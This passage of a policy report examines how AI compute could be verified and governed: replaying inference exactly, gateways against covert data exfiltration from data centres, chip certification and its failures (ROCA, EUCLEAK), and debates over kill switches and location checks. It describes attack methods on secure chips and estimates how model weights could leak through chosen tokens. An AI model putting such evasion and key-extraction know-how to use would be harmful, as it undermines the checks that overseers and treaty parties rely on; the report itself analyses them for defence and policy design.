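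Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the exact results of four Nvidia chip models, including the A100 and H100. A verifier could use it without owning the prover's hardware, as long as the prover logs one extra number per pass, the batch size. Rounding errors would then help identify the hardware and software behind an answer, so the prover could no longer use them as an excuse. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead replaces rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on a CPU and a GPU.

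These results cover running a model, not training one. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the model to adjust its weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the main overhead comes from making the attention part of this pass repeatable. Attention is the operation that relates each token to the others.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

A developer could declare some of the work in a data centre and quietly do other work there as well. The April 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues, which needs no processor that both sides trust, aims to make the hidden work useless by stopping its results from leaving. A gateway sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world:

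1. It overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data, which could otherwise carry hidden messages. The new values are random numbers that neither side controls, because each side commits to its own number before they reveal and combine them.
2. It holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. A passive glass splitter gives the prover a copy of that signal, so the prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
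4. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes. The prover has to supply the data behind them to a secure facility, which replays the work.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much data could still leak. If replays tolerate rounding differences, a prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing among the answers that would pass. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the prover controls every answer. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage, which makes Cankaya's later work on rounding more valuable. Faking hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

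Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. The design assumes that the gateway is the only way for data to leave the building, so guards and inspectors have to rule out hidden cables and radio signals.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, makes network taps and replay the main plan and zero-knowledge proofs a "tentative plan B" until they mature. Cankaya reasons that a state that wants to cheat on a treaty undetected has to evade every check, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. Cankaya also notes that no proof settles whether a mismatched hash came from cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for finding out.

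Because verification needs guards and inspectors, it could still expose some secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, makes the common suggestion that governments could check compliance with AI rules "without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets". That is fair for weights and data, since a verifier would see only hashes. But Cankaya's system would also monitor who enters the building, which machines they touch, and what radio signals and sounds the servers give off. A government might well consider those things secret in a military data centre.

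### Chips that nobody declared

A perfect proof from a declared data centre reveals nothing about a secret one. If smugglers did take 450,000 advanced chips into China in two years, they took about 28 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. To account for secret sites, Shavit's scheme includes the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart would also track chips instead of searching for hidden buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can spread a training run over many small sites.

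Once a verifier has a list of chips, it can do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which can be useful even when it is imperfect. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If replays confirm the declared work for 95% of those hours, 360,000 remain unexplained, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours, so a secret run of the same size would take about seven years using only the unexplained hours.

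Another option is to make large-scale training impractical without inspecting the computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to everything outside it. The slow link could carry answers to users, which are short text, but not the updates that chips exchange during training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for checking a similar property, and argues that serving users naturally has it and frontier training necessarily lacks it.

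Reinforcement learning weakens both ideas, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks and much of the computing goes into generating those attempts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates attempts on the 95% of its chips that are verified and calculates the model updates on the other 5%, in covert data centres. Training might continue at close to its usual efficiency, so the 5% that looked harmless in the accounting example could matter a great deal.

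Traffic records would make this harder, because the developer would have to keep bringing updated weights into the declared data centre, and a replay with the declared weights would no longer match the records. But the verifier would still need supply records and inspections to find the covert chips. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections could begin immediately, while most technical approaches need years of research. They add that access to buildings can often substitute for missing technology, so the current state of zero-knowledge proofs doesn't show that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify.

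### Replacing a broken algorithm

Commitments, signatures and proofs all rest on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, but one of those problems may become easy to solve while a chip that relies on it is still in use. Large quantum computers would break the most widely used signature schemes. NIST has therefore standardised replacements based on lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions), with ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for exchanging keys.

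Somebody could still find a faster way to solve lattice problems, with or without a quantum computer. In March 2025, NIST prepared for this by choosing HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. Nobody has publicly broken ML-DSA, so it is a reasonable choice for a chip, but it should not be the only signature scheme. The discoveries that American agencies announced on 2 December, which affect some cryptography now in use, make that caution more pressing.

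If a chip accepts instructions signed with only one algorithm and somebody breaks that algorithm, the manufacturer cannot safely send the chip a replacement algorithm, because an attacker could forge the same message. The chip therefore needs a second algorithm, based on different mathematics, when it leaves the factory. Signatures built only from hash functions are a natural choice, because quantum computers are not known to help much against hashes. They take up several kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common signature today, but the difference hardly matters for a weekly licence. If the chip accepted a change only when both signatures were valid, an attacker would have to break both algorithms.

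Some uses need protection against future attacks more urgently than others. A verifier who checks a proof today is unaffected if someone learns to forge such proofs in ten years. But a public key built into a chip, as in Petrie's off-switch design, has to stay secure for the life of the chip. Encrypted weights have to stay unreadable for as long as they are worth stealing, because a thief can store the encrypted file until they can decrypt it.

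Quantum-vulnerable cryptography is easiest to replace in the proof systems, because they are software. Most provers that can handle large models use elliptic curves, which a quantum computer would break. Xia and colleagues used a hash-based commitment instead to prove one block of a model. The proof grew about sevenfold, to 6.6 megabytes, but the prover took about a third less time and the verifier less than half as long. They found no open-source hash-based prover that runs a whole large model.

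If an algorithm can be replaced, whoever holds the update keys could also install a weaker scheme or drop a rule altogether. A treaty would therefore need to require several governments to sign each change, as the flexHEG design already does for new rules. Chips that never connect to a network would miss the change unless they had to renew their licences.

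## What would a security certificate show?

A government that relies on a chip's signature probably cannot test the chip itself. Banks and passport offices have the same problem, so they require certificates. A manufacturer pays an independent laboratory to attack its product, and a public agency or industry body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The certificate covers only particular claims, against an attacker of stated strength. For smart cards, that strength is given as a number, which makes it possible to estimate what a certified AI chip would withstand.

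### What each scheme certifies

A certificate under Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, confirms that a product meets a list of security claims. People often confuse the standard's two scales. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, mostly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design and its documents. The vulnerability scale, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, matters more for a governed chip because it reflects how strong an attacker the laboratory imitated.

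The European Union now runs its own version, called EUCC. Member states have been able to issue EUCC certificates since 27 February 2025, according to ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency. The older national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to atsec, an evaluation company. EUCC's "high" assurance label includes AVA_VAN.4, the highest level atsec's certification body may issue, although that level covers only attackers of "moderate" strength.

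FIPS 140-3 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and runs cryptographic algorithms. NIST runs the validation programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency. Laboratories mainly check that a module meets fixed requirements at one of four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and level 4 requires a complete protective envelope that responds to tampering. In Common Criteria evaluations at the upper levels, laboratories also have to look for new ways to attack the product.

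The payment industry has its own schemes. EMVCo, which the large card networks own, evaluates the chips in bank cards, and the PCI Security Standards Council approves the terminals that read them. Terminals are the closest commercial parallel to a governed chip, because a dishonest shopkeeper owns the device and can tamper with it undisturbed for hours. But card networks can refuse transactions from a terminal they distrust, while nobody has that power over an AI chip whose owner has removed its controls.

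Certification is slow. The market analysts ABI Research estimate in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* that FIPS 140-3 certification can easily cost $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. According to slides by Lawlor (2025) of the testing company Lightship Security, the validation programme had 236 modules in process and about 15 staff in September 2025, and had completed seven validations in August and September. At that rate the backlog would have taken more than five years to clear. Managers planned lighter reviews for some modules and aimed to have no queue by mid-2026. In a vendor's announcement, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) credits the programme with reducing delays, but the vendor's module still joined a queue that May.

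A FIPS 140-3 certificate stays active for five years. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips roughly every year, so a chip could be out of date before it was certified.

### One chip's certificates

The M7893 B11, a security chip made by the German manufacturer Infineon, illustrates the certification process. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) traced its certificates through public records.

1. The manufacturer writes a security target, which lists what the chip protects, the threats it should resist, the functions that resist them, and the conditions under which the claims hold. The laboratory tests those functions and no others.
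2. An accredited laboratory studies the design and attacks the chip. For a new chip at the top vulnerability level, the EU's guidance suggests about three person-months of testing.
3. The certification body reviews the laboratory's report. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, issued this chip's first certificate in 2014.
4. When the manufacturer changes the chip or its software, it applies for maintenance if the change is minor and for a new evaluation if it is not. By 2022 the BSI had issued five certificates and one maintenance report for the M7893 B11.
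5. Other companies build on the certified chip. Yubico put it into the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to online accounts.

Step 4 would cause trouble for AI chips because a certificate covers exact versions, while CNAS wanted a governed chip to run only with current firmware. Each urgent security patch would put the chip on a version no laboratory had examined. According to ENISA, an EUCC amendment of December 2025 revised the rules on this kind of continuity, so regulators at least recognise the problem.

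### Scoring an attack

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out how laboratories score attacks on smart cards. Industry attack experts still used this method in May 2026, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards group for secure chips. The method divides an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, an attacker finds the attack and makes it succeed once. In the exploitation phase, someone else follows written instructions to repeat it on another unit. The evaluator gives each phase points for the time, expertise, secret design information, number of samples and equipment it requires, then adds up the points.

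Thiebeauld (2015) published a worked example in which an attacker extracts an encryption key by statistically analyzing measurements taken while the chip runs. The table compares it with rough scores for two real attacks, Roche's attack on the YubiKey and TEE.fail, the interposer attack on Intel servers. Each cell gives the points for identification plus the points for exploitation. The smart-card scale does not officially apply to servers.

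| Factor | Thiebeauld's example | Roche's attack (estimate) | TEE.fail (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 3 | 5 + 3 | 5 + 3 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Secret knowledge of the design | 6 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 1 + 2 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Attackers the product still resists | Moderate | Enhanced-basic | Basic |

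The top rating, "high", requires every attack the laboratory finds to score at least 31, so none of these three products would qualify.

An attack can score 31 points without a state's resources. One expert with a machine costing over €200,000 might take more than a month to develop an attack and then up to a month to repeat it on each further chip. If the attack needs no secret knowledge and few samples, it scores 15 points for development and 16 for repetition, or 31 in total. A chip vulnerable to this attack could still receive the top rating. A smuggler would probably give up, since a month of expert work on a $30,000 chip leaves little profit. A hundred specialists, the team RAND assumes for a category 4 operation, could unlock about 1,200 chips a year at a month each. That is too few for a large training cluster, but a state could unlock a smaller one this way. The scale has no grade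 above "high" to distinguish chips that would resist attack for longer.

The method does penalise class breaks. If identification reveals a master key that every unit shares, exploitation earns no points, and the same expert with the same machine would score only 15, which is too low for any rating.

The scoring also rewards secrecy, which suits a card maker much better than a treaty. In Thiebeauld's example, 6 of the attack's 26 points come from needing closely guarded design information. Against a public design like flexHEG's, the same attack would score 20, and the chip's rating would drop from moderate to basic. The lower score is probably the right one to use when the attacker is a state, which may have obtained the documents anyway.

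### Two certified failures

On 16 October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues announced a flaw in the software library that Infineon's chips used to generate keys for RSA, a common public-key system. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found the flaw in devices with Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates going back to at least 2012, and estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices.

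An RSA private key consists of two large primes, and the public key is their product. Anyone who can split the product has the private key. Infineon's library generated each prime as

*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed, publicly computable number and only *k* and *a* are random. In a 512-bit key, *k* has 37 random bits and *a* has 62, so a 256-bit prime contains only 99 bits of randomness. The shortcut probably made key generation faster. It also let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one without ever touching the chip. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, put the worst-case cost at $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, with the average cost half as much. A faster method then promised to cut some of these costs more than tenfold, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023*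 (2017), which also reports that Estonia decided to update 760,000 identity cards.

The same flaw in a governed AI chip would have undermined every location check. Ten of the 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues sampled contained a vulnerable Trusted Platform Module, a chip that signs reports of the software a computer has loaded. Anyone who calculated its attestation key could forge those reports. At $2,000 to $20,000 per key, a smuggler could profit from copying the identity of a $30,000 chip, and the chip would show no sign of tampering.

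On 3 September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on the library that Infineon's chips used to make another kind of digital signature. The weak point was again *k*, the secret number that Sony reused. The chip has to divide by *k* to make a signature, and the time each step took in Infineon's library depended on *k*. Infineon disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was short enough for an attacker to try every possibility.

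Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe and an oscilloscope. The attack needs a few minutes with the opened device, up to a day of computing, and about €10,000 of equipment, and the attacker has to repeat it for each key. Roche believes that it affects every security chip that uses Infineon's library, and that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Infineon had a working fix by July 2024, but most chips already in use cannot receive it.

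Not every product with an affected chip is at risk, since large card makers often write their own libraries. Some German identity cards contain affected chips but were not vulnerable, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because most thieves steal passwords remotely.

### Why eighty evaluations missed it

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been under 2%. The evaluations were evidently not independent. When a company builds a passport on a certified chip, the laboratory evaluating the passport reuses the results of the chip's evaluation, and ENISA's rules forbid it to repeat that work using special test samples. So 80 certificates can rest on far fewer examinations of the same code.

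Evaluators also had less time than Roche. ENISA notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, while Roche worked on this one intermittently for two years and gave up at least once. Evaluators start from a catalogue of known methods, and to Roche's knowledge, nobody had previously shown that this way of dividing could leak secrets through a chip's emissions.

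That explanation does not excuse the failure to find ROCA. Nemec and colleagues found it without opening a chip or reading any code. They divided the keys by small primes and noticed that the remainders were unevenly distributed. A laboratory could have generated a few thousand keys and done the same. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only in compiled form, without its source code, which would have made the formula harder to spot. Roche, however, writes that evaluation laboratories do have access to the source. If so, they could read the code that contained EUCLEAK's flaw and still missed it.

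In an earlier case, Bernstein et al. calculated 184 private keys from government-issued smart cards that both the manufacturer and the certification authority advertised as certified. Ansper (2017) concludes, in slides about Estonia's cards, that certification does not mean a product is secure against known and unknown threats. Certificates still have some value because laboratories find flaws before products go on sale. Nobody has counted those flaws, but an uncertified chip would have had them as well.

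### When the buyer is the suspect

Smart-card evaluation transfers to governed chips better than Intel's and AMD's attestation schemes do because, unlike those schemes, it assumes that the attacker owns the device and can destroy samples. A smart-card laboratory would treat a €50 interposer as an obvious first attack to try.

Regulators could also use points to set a more precise requirement than "tamper-resistant". A rule could require every known attack to score at least 31, without counting points for secret knowledge. It could set a separate minimum for exploitation, as the rules for payment terminals do, because the difficulty of repeating an attack limits a smuggler with 10,000 chips. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) offers a similar method for larger enclosed devices, which resemble an AI server in a protective case more closely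 than a smart card does.

The size of AI chips makes them hard to certify. Roche explains that makers of security chips keep them simple so that evaluators can examine them. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a great deal of firmware. In 2026, GlobalPlatform's experts were still working out how to assess large, complicated software in a limited time. It would be far more practical to certify a small separate part, such as flexHEG's guarantee processor, and design the chip so that flaws elsewhere cannot defeat it.

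Other features of certification would need to change. Under Common Criteria, the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason not to be the strictest in the market. A regulator could instead assign laboratories and pay some of them to run two-year searches like the one that found EUCLEAK. Laboratories should also re-evaluate products when new attacks appear, without waiting for the manufacturer to change the product. ENISA suggests considering attacks three to five years ahead because banks replace cards about that often, but a treaty might have to rely on old chips for longer.

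Trust in the laboratory is the hardest part to transfer. EU states recognise one another's EUCC certificates, but the wider international arrangement generally recognises them only up to EAL2, a low level, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. ENISA assumes in its scoring that showing secret documents to an authorised laboratory does not make them less secret. That assumption may fail if the laboratory works for a rival government, because the evaluator and the attacker may be the same organisation.

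### Equipment that both sides must trust

Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, while the country that owns the warhead, called the host, wants to reveal nothing about its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a closed device that takes a detailed radiation measurement but shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

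Each side could cheat through that device. The host might build it to show green for an empty box, while the inspector might build it to record the warhead's secrets. Arms controllers therefore require two separate checks, which Tolk (2007) defines. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it. Certification is the host's procedure for ensuring that the equipment is safe and will not leak secrets. "Certification" has almost the opposite sense in Common Criteria, where a certificate reassures the buyer. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, stress that one system has to satisfy both parties.

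The two checks conflict because once one side has approved a device, any time the other side then spends alone with it could invalidate that approval. One remedy is to build extra copies and choose among them at random. If the host supplies 20 devices, two of them altered, and the inspector takes ten at random to dismantle at home, the chance that at least one of the ten is altered is 76%. For $30,000 AI chips this would cost $300,000, which is trivial for a treaty. But nobody has a reliable way to check billions of transistors part by part, as an inspector can do with a simple radiation detector.

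The data-centre gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed avoids some of this difficulty. The owner's copy of the outgoing signal meets the host's need for certification, and the verifier's replays support authentication.

Progress in arms control has been slow even with simple equipment. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) reports that researchers had by then worked on authentication and certification for about 30 years. Britain and Norway developed an information barrier together, and the UK government (2010) described the project as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state to collaborate on such research. The two countries were friendly and the project was unclassified. The United States and China are much less friendly, and they would be working with a device that is harder to inspect.

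A weak certificate might still help open negotiations. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* argues that measures which look more secure than they are can build confidence and serve as easily negotiated substitutes while experts develop rigorous ones. For AI chips, a first agreement might let each side's laboratories evaluate the same small component and exchange scores. However, officials might come to treat the substitute as the real safeguard. An agreement could reduce that risk by giving the first certificates an expiry date and setting the score their replacements must reach.

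## Why do security specialists object to kill switches?

A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip. It could worry security specialists even in a chip that passed the strictest laboratory tests, because testing can show how hard the switch is to misuse today, but not who will hold the keys in five years or whether foreign customers will buy the chip. An expiring licence is also a kill switch, because the issuer can stop the chip by declining to renew.

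### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal checks. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips (TRT World, 2025). It did not name the experts, and CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* found no public evidence for the accusation. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

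Nvidia denied the claim. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber called such controls a gift to hackers and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

Reber was answering both Washington and Beijing, and in CPO Magazine's view the message was aimed at least as much at Washington. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake with both governments, since it was earning billions of dollars a quarter in China and had lobbied hard to keep selling the H20 there. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter.

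Most of the prominent public criticism of controls on AI chips comes from vendors such as Nvidia, trade bodies such as the Semiconductor Industry Association, and people who work with them, including lobbyists. Supporters can have an interest too. Three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the Chip Security Act acknowledged that they develop location technology and would benefit, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state agency Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. Independent cryptographers developed their best-known arguments about a different device, and both sides now cite that device.

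### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting American officials listen in. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key:

1. Each chip left the factory with its own secret key. Two government agencies held half each, so neither could reconstruct the key alone.
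2. For every call, the two phones agreed on a new session key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. The chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the session key, encrypted with the chip's secret key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
4. Police with a court order could use the serial number to obtain both halves of the secret key, and then recover the session key.
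5. The receiving chip refused to decrypt a call unless the checksum was correct, so that callers could not simply leave the field out.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that step 5 was weak because it relied on a 16-bit checksum, which a random block passes about once in 65,536 tries. A block found this way satisfied the receiving chip but gave the police nothing useful. On a card from the same family of devices, each try took about 38 milliseconds, so the search took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for a phone call but practical for email.

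Blaze found a way for users to keep the NSA's encryption and shut the government out. Accounts of the episode often get this wrong. For example, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Clipper's technical failure is evidence that owners defeat controls, not that outsiders hijack them.

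The flaw was also easy to fix, since a 64-bit checksum would have taken about 22 billion years to beat at the same speed. But a longer checksum would not have created demand for the chip. The administration relied on voluntary adoption, at $16 to $26 a chip, and only one commercial phone ever included it. The project ended in 1996.

### How far the comparison goes

In 2015, when officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages, 15 cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, published *Keys Under Doormats*. They argued that guaranteed access would reverse good practice, such as deleting session keys after use so that a later theft doesn't expose past messages. They also argued that it would make systems more complex, and therefore more likely to have flaws, and that it would create stores of keys that would attract attackers. Finally,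 they asked which governments would get access to a product sold worldwide.

| | Clipper | Location check | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outside party can do | Listen to calls | Learn roughly where a chip is | Withhold permission to run |
| What a thief gains from the central store | Recorded and future calls | A list of sites | Unlimited licences |
| Would the victim notice misuse? | No | Probably not | Yes, the chip would stop |

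The argument about good practice does not apply to chip controls, because they do not need anyone's message keys. The argument about complexity applies to any added function, although a small one adds little complexity. The argument about stores of keys applies fully to licensing. The question about governments is probably harder for chips than it was for phones, because the purpose of an export control is to give one country power over equipment in another.

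CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison with Clipper because location checks need no new hardware, cannot read anyone's data and would be run openly by companies. That is a good answer for location checks, but not for a licensing scheme. Licensing would also leave data alone, but it would let an outside party disable chips, which Clipper never allowed.

### One more target

Between 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers tapped the phones of about 100 people on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister. They used interception functions that the manufacturer had built into the network's equipment for police use. Vodafone had not bought the option to use them. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had altered the code in its firewalls. The firewalls used a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and that cryptographers suspected of containing a backdoor. The intruder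 had replaced one constant in it, which apparently let them decrypt customers' traffic. These cases are much better evidence than Clipper that built-in access attracts attackers.

They also show that a dormant function is still a risk. The version of the Chip Security Act in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) exempts chips in the United States and covers only those meant for data centres, so it would affect few of the hospital scanners and air-traffic radars that Reber mentioned. But manufacturers prefer to make one version of a chip, so a circuit that disables exported chips would probably also be present, though unused, in chips sold in the United States. Manufacturers could leave location software off those chips.

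A location check gives an attacker much less to take than a kill switch does. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) warns that a global record would expose sensitive sites. CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would hold the data and contact officials only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June 2026 text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. *Keys Under Doormats* cited the 2015 theft of millions of personnel files from the US government as a warning about such central stores. Anyone who copied the chip record would know where foreign data centres are but could not switch any of them off.

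Manufacturers already hold something close to a kill switch, because anyone with Nvidia's firmware-signing key could write an update that disables chips. But owners decide when to install an update and can try it on a few machines first. They cannot postpone the new permissions that a licensed chip has to keep accepting.

### A stolen key and a lost one

Reber also warns of "single points of failure". If chips obeyed a signed "off" message, a thief with the signing key could stop every machine the message reached. With Petrie's licences, a thief could only grant permission to run. That would end the regulator's control, but honest customers' machines would keep running.

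Letting licences expire therefore removes the worst result of a theft, but it makes an outage at the issuer more dangerous. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software, with no attack involved, cut off mobile data for tens of millions of customers in Britain for most of a day. If operators held month-long licences and renewed them every two weeks, they could survive an outage of at least two weeks, though stolen chips would also keep working for longer.

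Splitting the authority to issue licences among several key holders reduces the risk from both stolen keys and unreachable holders. Suppose a licence needs signatures from five of seven holders, the same threshold the flexHEG design sets for new rules. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each key, the chance of obtaining at least five is about six in a million. If each holder also has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable, renewal fails about 0.4% of the time, compared with 5% for a single holder.

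Those figures depend on the keys being independent. If all seven holders bought the same model of key-storage device, one flaw like the one in Infineon's library could expose every key. Political independence among the holders creates a different risk, because any three of the seven could stop renewals by refusing to sign. Clipper's designers also split each key, but between two agencies of the same government, which did nothing to reassure a foreign buyer.

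### Disclosure and trust

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, while location software would be open. The distinction is sound, and Nvidia's Reber drew a similar one when he wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

Nvidia had called Fleet Intelligence optional, but cloud companies outside the United States must now run it. Martin says the tool is open source, so customers can inspect it, and nothing in Nvidia's announcement suggests that it can stop a chip. Still, the change shows that a vendor can turn a voluntary feature into a condition of sale within 16 months, as a suspicious buyer would expect.

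Disclosing a kill switch addresses the objection to secrecy, but it does not give the buyer control. A Chinese data centre that knew how an American kill switch worked would have more reason to avoid the chip than one that only suspected there was a switch. Suspicion can still hurt a vendor. In the H20 dispute, bills in Congress were enough to prompt the summons, even though no switch was known to exist. China also had Huawei's competing chips to promote, so the summons is weak evidence of what private buyers feared.

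The drafting history of the *Chip Security Act* gave buyers some grounds for concern. The 2025 U.S. Senate bill ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. It also allowed further mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective the Commerce Secretary considered appropriate. The June 2026 House text drops both provisions and adds that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

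The clause only stops anyone from reading the Act as an order to require kill switches, so CAIS Action Fund overstates it by calling it an explicit ban. It does not forbid the Secretary from requiring them under other powers, and the next clauses preserve the department's existing enforcement authority. The final wording may differ. On 3 December Tim Scott approved attaching the Act to the defence bill, which was the last agreement it needed, according to Faisal, and leaders expected to release the package within days. Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would go much further.

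### Flaws that nobody can patch

Reber called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The Nintendo Switch is an example of how damaging permanent code can be. However, software can partly fix some hardware flaws, including Reber's own examples, Spectre and Meltdown, although those fixes slowed processors somewhat.

How far the objection applies depends on whether the designer puts the function in hardware or software. The June 2026 text does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so manufacturers could repair a faulty check with an update. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that older chips might keep their flaws as the rules changed. Keeping those chips patched would be a real burden, but data centres already do the same for all their other software.

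A disabling circuit in silicon can fail open, which gives the owner an unrestricted chip, or fail closed, which stops an honest customer's chip with no way to restart it through an update. Occasional failures would hardly matter, because a cluster of 100,000 chips already has about 300 hardware faults a week at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 run. But identical circuits tend to fail together, and a fault that stopped all 100,000 chips on the same day would be a disaster. A designer could add a signed command that permanently turns off the licence check, but a smuggler would want that command more than anything else in the system.

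### Who bears the risk

Hoefer argues that tracking would burden responsible companies and do little to stop smugglers, who already have networks for hiding the final buyer. Clipper and the games consoles support the second claim, since determined owners often defeated their controls. To reassure critics, CAIS Action Fund says the chip's owner would control the location software, but then a smuggler who owns the chip would control it too.

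Location checks and kill switches both burden honest owners more than smugglers who remove them, but this imbalance is tolerable for a location check. Honest owners only have to run a small program, and a chip whose check has been removed stops responding, which gives investigators a lead. A smuggler who removes a kill switch escapes it entirely, while everyone else still risks a shutdown.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 5 million legally owned chips and 200,000 smuggled ones, and that a kill switch stops half of the smuggled chips for a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance that a fault or an attack stops every legally owned chip for a week. The switch denies smugglers 5.2 million chip-weeks, while legal owners lose an expected 50,000. But a class break, a single exploit that works on every chip of the same design, would remove almost all of the benefit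 and leave the risk in place. An enemy who could trigger the switch would also choose a critical time, such as the first week of a war, when each lost chip-week could easily be worth more than a hundred in peacetime.

### Reporting, limiting and disabling

| Objection | Reporting location | Limiting what a chip can do | Disabling a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more target | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
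| One key affects many machines | Cannot stop them | Only if someone can change the limit after sale | Expiry and shared keys help with theft, less with outages |
| Buyers lose trust | Some, more if compulsory | Some | Severe |
| Nobody can patch it | Mostly answered by using software | Strong for limits in silicon | Strong for switches in silicon |
| Owners remove it and honest users pay | True, but silence is a clue and the cost is low | True, and honest users lose flexibility | True, and honest users face shutdowns |

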